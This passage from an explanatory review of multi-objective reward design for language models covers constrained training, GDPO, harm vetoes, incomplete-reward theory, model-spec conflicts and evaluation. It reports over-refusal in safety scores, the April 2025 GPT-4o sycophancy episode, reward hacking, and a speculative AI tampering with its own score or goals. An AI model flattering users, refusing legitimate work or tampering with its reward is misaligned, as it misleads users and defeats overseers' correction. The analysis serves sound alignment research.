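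Li and colleagues compare later methods by how far they train the policy between updates of the multiplier. *Safe RLHF* takes a few training steps each time, which uses little compute but gives no guarantee about the last model. A 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues trains the policy almost to its best before each update, which is steadier but uses much more compute. In 2024, Huang and colleagues avoided alternating between the policy and the multiplier. Because of the penalty for leaving the starting model, a formula gives the ideal policy for any multiplier, so they could find the multipliers first and train the model once. However, a real network may not reach the policy in the formula.

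*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents another method, MOPO, which maximises one goal while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. MOPO also uses formulas for its updates and scales to models with billions of parameters.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the others:

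advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Unlike older algorithms such as PPO, it doesn't need a second network to predict rewards.

Developers with several goals often add the rewards together before making this comparison. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information. Suppose a model gives two answers, each scored on two pass-or-fail tests worth one point each. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are (0, 1). If the other passes both, the totals are (0, 2). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into (−0.71, 0.71), so the model gets no extra credit for meeting the second goal.

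GDPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them up. Total rewards of (0, 1) still give advantages of (−0.71, 0.71), but (0, 2) now gives (−1.41, 1.41). GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole batch so that adding goals doesn't make the updates larger.

Opposite advantages can still cancel. If two of three answers pass only the first test and the third passes only the second, the two sets of advantages are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15). With equal weights these add up to zero, as they would under GRPO. (*GDPO* presents this as a case where its method keeps a signal, but that requires unequal weights.)

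Liu and colleagues trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The table gives results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Each cell shows the share of answers that were correct, then the share that were over the token limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
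| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both goals for all three models, but every trained model was less accurate than before training. The differences were smaller on four easier sets of problems, where GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate. In a separate test, where a small model had to call software tools in a fixed format, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. When the division by the standard deviation was simply left out, the model never learned the format.

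### When one goal is easier than the other

Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. In the maths experiment, both algorithms reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell.

Halving the weight on length can have almost no effect. When Liu and colleagues cut it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

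A conditional reward works better. It pays for the easier goal only when the answer also meets the harder one:

length reward = 1 if the answer is short enough and correct, otherwise 0

With this change, the AIME accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 also had a steadier effect, with answers exceeding the limit more and more often.

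For pass-or-fail rewards, this is the same as multiplying the length score by the correctness score, much as OpenAI's safe-completions multiply helpfulness by safety. The study assistant could use the same method for approval, which is easy to earn with praise, by getting credit for it only if the student could then solve a similar problem alone. This requires a result for every conversation, which a quick exercise could provide. If students rarely passed the exercise, the assistant would learn little about what they approve of.

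### Applying multipliers to normalised scores

Combining GRPO with multipliers creates a further problem, which Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse. If training adds up the weighted scores first and then divides by the standard deviation of the total, each goal's real influence is

effective weight = λ · (spread of that goal's scores) / (spread of the total)

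Suppose the task scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.4, the wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the two are unrelated. The task score has a weight of 1.

| Multiplier on wellbeing | Spread of the total | Task's effective weight | Wellbeing's effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

Doubling the multiplier λ from 1 to 2 increases wellbeing's influence by only 39% and cuts the task's influence by almost a third. Rare violations have an even weaker effect because they leave the score with little spread. The multiplier update relies on enforcement strengthening in proportion to λ, which doesn't happen here.

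Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each score separately, as GDPO does, and apply the multipliers afterwards. They tested this on a driving benchmark with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The model had to avoid causing collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the correct direction, each in 99% of cases. The benchmark's overall score multiplies the scores for these requirements by a measure of progress and comfort, so one violation makes the score for that scene 0.

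| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Overall score used as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Weighted sum, weights tuned by hand | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Multipliers applied before normalising | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Multipliers applied after normalising | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Multipliers with PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Training directly on the overall score made that score worse. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication, because a model that breaks any one requirement gets 0, no matter how close it came to meeting the others. Any reward that multiplies strict pass-or-fail scores could have the same problem. OpenAI's reward gives partial credit for borderline safety, which should reduce it.

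Applying the multipliers after normalising gave the best result on real scenes, and PPO did slightly better on synthetic ones, but none of these methods met all the targets. On real scenes, the best method avoided collisions in 95.7% of cases and stayed on the drivable area in 92.8%, against a target of 99%. Constrained training greatly improved compliance but did not guarantee it in scenes the model hadn't trained on.

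A test on school-level word problems supports making the harder goal a constraint. The main goal was short reasoning, and correctness was a constraint. The largest model got 88.7% right with this method and 76.8% with GDPO, whose answers were half as long. PPO with multipliers reached 89.1% at that size but did much worse with the two smaller models.

### A veto for serious harm

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, used a simulated patient to train a language model as a caregiver for people with dementia. Their reward combines a main goal with goals about a person more directly than the rewards in the maths and driving tests do. It scores whether the caregiver completes a task, such as giving medication, whether it treats the patient with dignity, and how the patient is at the end. It also gives credit on each turn if the patient becomes less distressed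 or resistant. A separate judge model flags serious violations, such as agreeing to a second dose of pills or threatening a patient who is crying.

If safety is one score in a sum, a high score on another goal can outweigh a violation. Suppose one of ten conversations contains a violation. Under GDPO, its normalised safety score is −3, and the other nine each get +0.33. If the conversation with the violation is two standard deviations above average on each of two other goals, its total is +1, and training makes it more likely. Song and colleagues say that GDPO permits this, but they did not measure how often it happened.

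The method replaces the whole score of a violating conversation with −16, so no amount of progress or comfort can make up for a violation. The five other scores are ranks between −1 and 1, so a safe conversation always scores at least −5.

| Training | Quality of care (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 22.4% |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
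| Full method without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Full method | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto produced most of the gain in safety. It slightly reduced the quality of care when the researchers added it to GDPO alone, but not when the model also received feedback on each turn. About one conversation in 50 still contained a violation, because a veto during training only makes violations less likely. The patients were simulated, and language models judged both quality and safety. Six caregivers and four other experts also compared conversations and preferred the full method, although their ratings covered care, not the rate of violations.

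### Goals that pull the model in different directions

Training computes a gradient for each goal, which is a list of small changes to the model's parameters that would raise that goal's score fastest. Two gradients conflict if following one lowers the other goal's score. For example, a model with two parameters might have a task gradient of (1, 0) and a wellbeing gradient of (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which leaves the task score unchanged. If the task has priority, training can remove the part of the wellbeing gradient that opposes the task gradient, which leaves (0, 1). Adding the task gradient to this gives (1, 1), a step that raises the task score and leaves wellbeing unchanged.

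*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao et al., 2026) uses this kind of projection, with or without a priority goal. It also rebalances gradients that agree, because the larger one can otherwise outweigh the smaller. The method beat GRPO and GDPO on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by reward models. Most of the improvement came from the rebalancing, which suggests that conflict between gradients was not the main obstacle. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) instead limits the size of the correction, so that resolving a conflict doesn't give a minor goal more weight than the user assigned it.

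In *GD2PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) drop any answer that scores above average on one goal and below average on another. This raised average scores and showed that conflicts between helpfulness and safety persisted throughout training. But dropping these answers could remove important lessons. For example, the assistant would never learn to avoid giving a student a finished essay that pleases them but teaches them nothing, because that answer would be dropped.

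### Choosing a threshold

A threshold is easier to set when its unit is easy to understand. Roy and colleagues recommend constraints on how often something happens, such as an agent spending at most 1% of its time on lava. If the cost function is abstract, developers may have to train an unconstrained system first to learn what values are normal. For the study assistant, the designer could require that no more than 5% of students fall below a wellbeing score of 0.5.

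The multiplier's final value helps in choosing the threshold, because it is the rate at which the reward for the main goal falls as the threshold is tightened. The table applies this to average wellbeing in the running example, ignoring any penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Threshold | Best policy | Task score | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Driven | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 40% Driven, 60% Balanced | 0.83 | 0.8 |
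| 0.65 | 20% Driven, 80% Balanced | 0.79 | 0.8 |
| 0.80 | Half Balanced, half Cautious | 0.575 | 1.75 |
| 0.95 | None | | Rises without limit |

A multiplier of 0 means that the threshold has no effect. At 0.8, raising the threshold by 0.01 lowers the task score by 0.008. Above a threshold of 0.70, the loss per 0.01 more than doubles, because the assistant has to start acting Cautious, which means writing nothing. A designer with no strong reason to pick another number could reasonably choose 0.70, the highest threshold before the loss jumps. The driving results also suggest training with a stricter threshold than the one the finished system has to meet.

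### When no policy meets the threshold

With a threshold of 0.95, even Cautious falls short by 0.05, so the multiplier grows by at least 0.1 in every round. Once it passes 1.75, the assistant always acts Cautious, and further increases only change the size of the updates. Capping the multiplier, or using weights that add up to 1, keeps training stable but doesn't make the threshold reachable. The convergence proofs don't apply here because they assume that some policy can satisfy the constraints.

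A multiplier can keep rising even when the threshold is achievable. In the driving experiment, applying the multipliers before normalising left the drivable-area requirement unmet even when it had nearly all the weight. Applying them afterwards brought compliance closer to the target. A developer can check whether a threshold is achievable by training a version on wellbeing alone. If it reaches 0.96, the threshold is achievable and the problem is in the training or a conflict with another constraint. If it stops at 0.90, the developer has to change something else.

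The best change is often to give the assistant more options, such as referring a struggling student to a human tutor, because this can raise the highest wellbeing that any policy achieves. Otherwise the designer can lower the threshold, or rank the constraints and relax the least important one. Lowering the threshold is reasonable if 0.95 was a guess. If students come to harm below that number, the designer should not release the assistant for that use.

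## Whether added goals remove conflicts or create them

Designers usually add a goal to a reward to prevent a harm that the existing goals don't cover. This sometimes works, but the new goal can also weaken one that was already preventing a different harm. A mathematical model of incomplete rewards supports adding goals, while one ChatGPT update shows how an added goal can backfire.

### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

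*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, models a person who cares about many attributes of the world but can include only some of them in a robot's reward. The model makes four assumptions:

- The person is better off with more of any attribute.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses more of them.
- Each attribute has a minimum level.
- The robot considers only the reward and keeps raising it as far as it can.

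So if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the reward leaves out is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them slightly and increase its reward by using the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the wellbeing of the community (D). Users' attention is limited, so the four compete:

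utility = A + B + C + D, where A² + B² + C² + D² is at most 100

The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose both start at 1, diversity and wellbeing start at 7, and no attribute can fall below 0. The table shows what happens as the system raises the reward, assuming it treats the two rewarded attributes alike and the two omitted ones alike.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Reward | Utility |
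|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimizing the incomplete reward does some good, because revenue and engagement start low and raising them does little harm. Past the midpoint, each further gain does more harm than good. The reward keeps rising throughout, so a designer who watched only the reward would not notice the change.

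Adding goals helps in this example. If the system maximises the sum of the attributes in its reward, utility ends at 10 with revenue alone, 14.1 with two attributes, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. But the weights matter too. If the reward includes all four attributes but gives revenue ten times the weight of each of the others, utility ends at 12.8, lower than with two equally weighted attributes.

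The three-attribute reward also does well only because the missing attribute can't fall below 0. The paper's main theorem covers cases where it can fall much further. The theorem assumes, roughly, that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad for the person. This is true, for example, when further gains in each attribute are worth less and less compared with the resources they use. Under this condition, for any level of utility, optimising an incomplete reward will eventually push the person below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This applies even if the reward covers 99 of 100 attributes.

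The theorem therefore supports making the list of goals complete more than making it longer. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that a perfect list is routinely impossible, for reasons similar to those that make business contracts incomplete. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces the resulting behaviour, which economists know well, to a 1991 result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that people shift their effort toward the tasks their employer can measure.

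### Revising the reward as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose instead to keep changing an incomplete reward. At each review, the person rewards the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. At the start of the example, one more unit of resources adds about 0.5 to utility if it goes to revenue or engagement, and 0.07 if it goes to diversity or wellbeing. The person should therefore reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then stop the system.

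Another repair is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. This is safe but can prevent any improvement. Diversity and wellbeing take up 98 of the 100 units at the start, so if they are held fixed, revenue and engagement cannot rise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves that combining the two repairs reaches the best possible state. In each round, the person rewards the attribute with the most to gain and the one with the least, and the robot keeps the others fixed. Rewarding revenue and diversity brings both to 5 and utility to 18. Rewarding engagement and wellbeing then brings those to 5 and utility to 20.

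These guarantees also assume that the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews, and lets people change its reward. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The person must also know the level of every attribute, including community wellbeing, which the paper describes as extremely hard to measure. Still, a review every few months can use slow questionnaires that would be useless for scoring single replies, so revising the reward is more realistic than including everything from the start.

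### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who jokingly proposed opening a soggy cereal cafe. The chatbot answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

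OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This goal was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

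OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the combination had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

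A formula from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, shows how a new signal can have this effect while the old one stays in place. Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief and the model can either agree or correct it. If each kind of reply has a fixed reward, ideal training gives

odds of agreeing = starting odds × e^(β × gap)

where the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. In an invented example, the untrained model agrees 20% of the time and β is 5. The main signal scores corrections 0.3 higher, and the users' ratings score agreement 0.5 higher.

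| Weight on users' ratings | Gap in favour of agreeing | How often the model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 5% |
| 0.3 | −0.15 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | +0.20 | 40% |

The main signal keeps its full weight in every row. When the new signal has a weight of 0.3, the correction still earns more reward than agreement, but the model agrees twice as often as it did without the new signal. A designer who checked only which reply scored higher would miss this increase.

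Shapira and colleagues also propose a penalty on agreement just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before this training. In the last row of the table, a penalty of 0.2 would do this. An added goal can therefore limit the damage from another added goal. But agreement would return only to 20%, not to the 5% achieved with the main signal alone. The developer also has to recognise when a user is mistaken, which is much easier in arithmetic than in a quarrel with a partner.

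### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred its replies to those of other candidate versions and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model felt off, and staff created a discussion channel about its sycophancy. OpenAI's written guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but its release process did not test for it. The company released the model because of the positive results from users and later called this "the wrong call".

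The user trials were poorly suited to finding this fault because they measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and usage, all of which flattery can raise. A test based on the same kind of approval as an added reward will tend to miss the faults that reward encourages.

This case is good evidence that a plausible added goal can do harm in a real product, but weaker evidence of how much harm the goal did. OpenAI does not report the weights of its signals or results for the same update without the ratings. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its teams later concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which supports the company's first explanation. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, including the March version that the company had just restored, so the April change can't account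 for all of ChatGPT's sycophancy.

The problem extends beyond users' ratings. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that adding a component to a reward can create an unintended incentive, and recommends checking the behaviour that the combined reward produces. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a fixed sum can favour the easier goals even when every score in it is meaningful.

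### Conflicts among written rules

Developers also add goals by writing them down, and conflicts between them are hard to spot in a long document. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts. They started with 3,307 values that earlier research had found Claude models expressing in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three language models write requests in which an assistant could not fully serve both values. They also generated versions in which the user clearly favored one value. This produced more than 410,000 requests, from which they selected a varied set of 300,000.

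Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. One of them, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote a scale for each request, from 0 for replies that strongly opposed a value to 6 for those that strongly favoured it. An automated process then scored the twelve answers on that scale. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

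A student with a programming assignment due the next day asked for only the finished code. Three Claude models instead offered to guide the student through the assignment. Zhang and colleagues count this as a possible case of excessive caution, but a designer who wanted the model to help students learn might consider it a success.

Models from different companies may disagree simply because their developers want different things, so Zhang and colleagues also checked five OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. Three models, including one of the five being tested, judged each answer, and a majority vote decided whether to flag it as breaking the guidelines or as unclear. The table gives results for 1,000 requests of each type.

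| Answers flagged | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the 5 OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

When five different answers all fail, the guidelines may leave no acceptable answer. In such cases, the researchers found rules that contradicted each other. For instance, the rule to assume that users have good intentions clashed with safety limits when a risky request might have come from a legitimate researcher. Other rules were vague. Two answers took opposite sides on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, and both failed the requirement to be objective. The guidelines were also too coarse in places. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused and every answer passed, although only some suggested safer alternatives.

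The 70,000 cases don't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote every request to force a trade-off. Disagreement between models is also only an indirect sign of a faulty rule. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that models may disagree because they were trained differently, and that they can all resolve a real contradiction in the same way and so never disagree. The three judges also agreed with one another on only 68% to 77% of answers.

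Xie and colleagues looked for conflicts in the text of the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. They split it into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and asked a language model to find concrete situations in which following one rule would mean breaking another. The model proposed 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one, a developer wants a sentence translated without comment, but the sentence contains a false claim, and another rule requires the assistant to point it out. OpenAI responded positively to the report and began discussing the conflicts internally.

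Another of the five examples concerns a parent who describes putting their child at risk and then says, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery. This example is weaker because the rules don't strictly contradict each other: an assistant that declines to reassure the parent breaks neither. However, the guidelines leave unclear where kindness ends and flattery begins, which is a serious gap for an assistant with goals about wellbeing.

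Adding rules can also change how a judge applies the existing ones. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models a simplified Model Spec with 57 rules. In one scenario, a chatbot tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules. A model's verdict on the whole set conflicted with its separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with 57.

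Part of that increase is arithmetic, because a single stray verdict among 57 can cause a mismatch. But the models also judged most individual rules differently when they saw the full set, almost always more leniently. Leniency can be right when one rule sensibly limits another, but if the developer intended a rule as a strict constraint, training on the judge's verdicts would enforce it less strictly than the developer thinks.

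### Whether one goal can displace the rest

A more speculative worry is that goals within one AI system might compete until one displaces the others. Suppose a company trains a system to make paperclips and to like helping people, and the system later becomes able to edit its own goals. Dropping the goal of helping people would let it make slightly more paperclips.

A system that gives equal weight to making paperclips and helping people might have to choose between making 90 paperclips while doing 50 units of good, and making 100 paperclips while doing none. It would value the first option at 140 and the second at 100. If it could remove its goal of helping people, it would judge that change by its current goals, so it would keep both. More generally, a system that predicts accurately has no reason to replace its goals just to act differently, because it could take the same actions without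 changing them.

The goal about people can still be outweighed without any editing. If it has weight w, helping people is worth 90 + 50w, which is less than 100 when w is below 0.2. The system would then ignore people even though it still has a goal of helping them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a similar example of a restaurant agent with accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some ways of trading the two off, its best choice is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The language models that Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested behaved somewhat similarly when they began maximising one of two resources, although this lowered their reward.

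Real systems also don't calculate a plan's value exactly. Many estimate it with a trained network, and in the equal-weight example an error of more than 40 points could make dropping the goal about people look worthwhile. Whether such a system kept its goals would depend on how its developers trained the network and how the system compared possible futures.

Competition is a greater risk if each goal has a separately trained component, since one component could gain influence by disabling another. A single policy trained on a combined score has no competing components, but it might tamper with the score. One suggested safeguard is to include goals about people's freedom and their control over AI, so that early steps toward tampering would lower the score. This works only if the system can't alter the measurements of those goals first.

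Combining the scores with a concave function, as Smith and colleagues do, protects each goal better. One proposal applies such a function to a broad set of human needs and caps how much each need can add, so a gain on one need cannot make up for a serious loss on another.

Critics object that the thought experiment skips the hard part by assuming that training has already produced a system that cares about people. It addresses only the easier question of whether that care would last. Nobody has a reliable definition of caring about people, or a reliable way to train a powerful system to do it. If developers had both, they could build a system that cared only about people, and the paperclip goal would be irrelevant.

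Defenders reply that the definition doesn't have to be exact. Developers can combine what people say they want, what they choose, and physical signs such as lack of sleep. Each measure is flawed, but balancing them may come closer to what people want than using any one alone. Critics answer that a powerful system will eventually meet situations where an approximate definition fails, and that one such failure could be catastrophic.

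The critics are right that if none of the scores reflects care for people, no formula for combining them can add it. The defenders' reply is convincing only when the measures have different faults. In the GPT-4o case, several measures agreed because flattery improved all of them. A test of whether a student can solve a similar problem alone the next day would be less likely to share that fault. The consequences of failure also matter. OpenAI could withdraw its model within days, so it had a chance to correct an approximate goal. An equally approximate goal would be much more dangerous in a system that people could not correct, as the model of incomplete rewards also implies.

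### Matching the remedy to the conflict

Adding a goal is the right remedy when a reward omits something people value, but it often turns an unnoticed loss into an explicit trade-off that needs its own remedy. The table compares the remedies for the three kinds of conflict.

| Conflict | Another goal | A better measure | A human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off between sound goals | Makes an ignored loss count, but doesn't settle how much to accept | Gives the size of the loss | Main remedy: set the weight or threshold |
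| Gap between a goal and its proxy | Limits the damage if its errors are different | Main remedy | Needed to decide what to measure |
| Contradictory rules | Helps only if it settles which rule has priority | No help | Main remedy: rank the rules or limit their scope |

OpenAI later faced a trade-off between warmth and safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions, and that experts considered it safer. But some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Even with perfect measures of warmth and harm, the company would still have had to decide how much warmth to give up to reduce harm. It let customers pick the chatbot's personality.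 This accommodates different tastes, but the people most at risk from constant validation may choose the friendliest setting.

The problem with the April update was mainly a proxy gap, because a thumbs-up is a poor measure of whether a reply served the user well. Giving the ratings less weight would have reduced the harm without making them a better measure. Just after the rollback, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure, but like other judgements in hindsight, it misses mistakes that users never discover, so it too will need revision. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recommends treating every such measure as fallible evidence that should be stress-tested, and revised after failures.

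No measurement can decide whether an assistant should reassure the worried parent or be frank with her, so someone has to rank the two rules or state when each applies. The Model Spec settles many conflicts by ranking its sections by authority, but the five conflicts that Xie and colleagues confirmed are between rules of equal rank. When Liao and colleagues used a language model to revise their 57 rules, the two best versions added explicit priorities and exemptions. With these versions, the judge went from inconsistent to consistent in 18% and 21% of all test scenarios, and from consistent to inconsistent in 4%.

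Software can help find and draft such changes, but a consistent rule can still be a bad one, so Liao and colleagues want people to check every revision. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar process. Models from different vendors apply the rules to real conversations, and their disagreements reveal possible gaps in the rules. A person then decides what the rule should require, and an AI system redrafts it and checks it against the other rules.

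## Testing whether the finished system meets its goals

Suppose a school is deciding whether to adopt the study assistant, and the developer reports that the combined reward rose throughout training. The school learns very little from this, because a change that lowers wellbeing can still raise the combined reward. For example, when the task has most of the weight, switching from Balanced (which plans the essay with the student) to Driven (which writes it) raises the combined reward but lowers wellbeing.

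The school therefore needs a separate score for each goal. It also needs at least one measure that the developer left out of the reward, so that the system could not learn to exploit it during training. For example, the school could count how many students can solve a similar problem alone the next day.

### Comparing versions on two goals

A developer may have several versions of the assistant, each trained with different weights on the goals. The simplest way to compare them is to plot their scores and find the Pareto front, which is the set of versions for which no other version does better on one goal without doing worse on another. If a new version scores higher than the old one on every goal, the developer can choose it without deciding how much each goal matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results at release, plots how often a model handles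 harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in both respects.

Plotting both goals helps show when a model scores well on safety by refusing too much. The same system card warns that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) may be due to a broader tendency to refuse, even when a request is legitimate.

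Being on the Pareto front is by itself a weak reason to choose a system. Cautious is on the front although it never writes any of the essay. Adding goals also makes the front easier to reach. Driven beats Pleasing on both the task and wellbeing, but Pleasing joins the front once approval counts as a third goal, because it flatters students.

Researchers also use single numbers to summarise a set of versions. Hypervolume, with two goals, is the area of the graph in which at least one version does as well or better on both goals, measured from a chosen reference point. Driven scores 0.95 on the task and 0.45 on wellbeing, and Cautious scores 0.40 and 0.90. Measured from (0, 0), their hypervolume is

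0.95 × 0.45 + 0.40 × (0.90 − 0.45) = 0.608

The first product is the rectangle below Driven, and the second is the part of Cautious's rectangle that lies above it.

Expected utility measures how well a set of versions serves the people who will use the system. A utility function turns a version's scores into one number that reflects what a particular user cares about. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that when nobody knows this function in advance, a developer can train a set of versions and choose among them later. To rate the set, a tester lists some plausible utility functions, finds the highest total any version gets under each, and averages those totals. Suppose three equally common kinds of student put a weight of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 on the task and the rest on wellbeing. If the developer offers Driven and Cautious, the highest totals are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85, which average 0.783.

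The table compares that pair with Balanced alone (0.75 on the task, 0.70 on wellbeing). In the last row, every student wants the highest task score but gets no value from a version that scores below 0.6 on wellbeing.

| Measure | Driven and Cautious | Balanced alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | **0.608** | 0.525 |
| Hypervolume from (0.40, 0.45) | 0 | **0.088** |
| Expected utility with the three sets of weights | **0.783** | 0.725 |
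| Expected utility with a minimum for wellbeing | 0.40 | **0.75** |

The winner under expected utility depends on which students the developer assumes, and the winner under the other measure depends on the reference point, so a developer who reports either measure should also report that choice. Both measures rate a set of versions, and expected utility assumes that each student gets the version that suits them. If the school will receive only one version, it needs the scores for that version.

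### How often, how badly and for whom

A constraint needs a different test because the school wants to know about the cases that break it. Suppose the developer promises that average wellbeing will be at least 0.6 and that no more than 5% of students will fall below 0.5, and the school tries the assistant with 1,000 students, 100 of whom were already struggling.

| Students | Average wellbeing | Share below 0.5 | Average score of those below 0.5 |
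|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.70 | 4.4% | 0.33 |
| 900 others | 0.72 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 100 struggling | 0.48 | 35% | 0.30 |

The assistant passes both tests overall, but more than a third of the struggling students fall below the minimum, and they fall much further below it than the others do. Because the group is small, its results have little effect on the totals.

One remedy is a summary that gives more weight to whoever is worst off. Vamplew and colleagues describe the generalised Gini function, which sorts people's or groups' scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With weights of ⅔ and ⅓, the two groups' averages give ⅔ × 0.48 + ⅓ × 0.72 = 0.56, below the threshold of 0.6. But the weights are another choice to make, and a table with a row for each group shows the problem more clearly.

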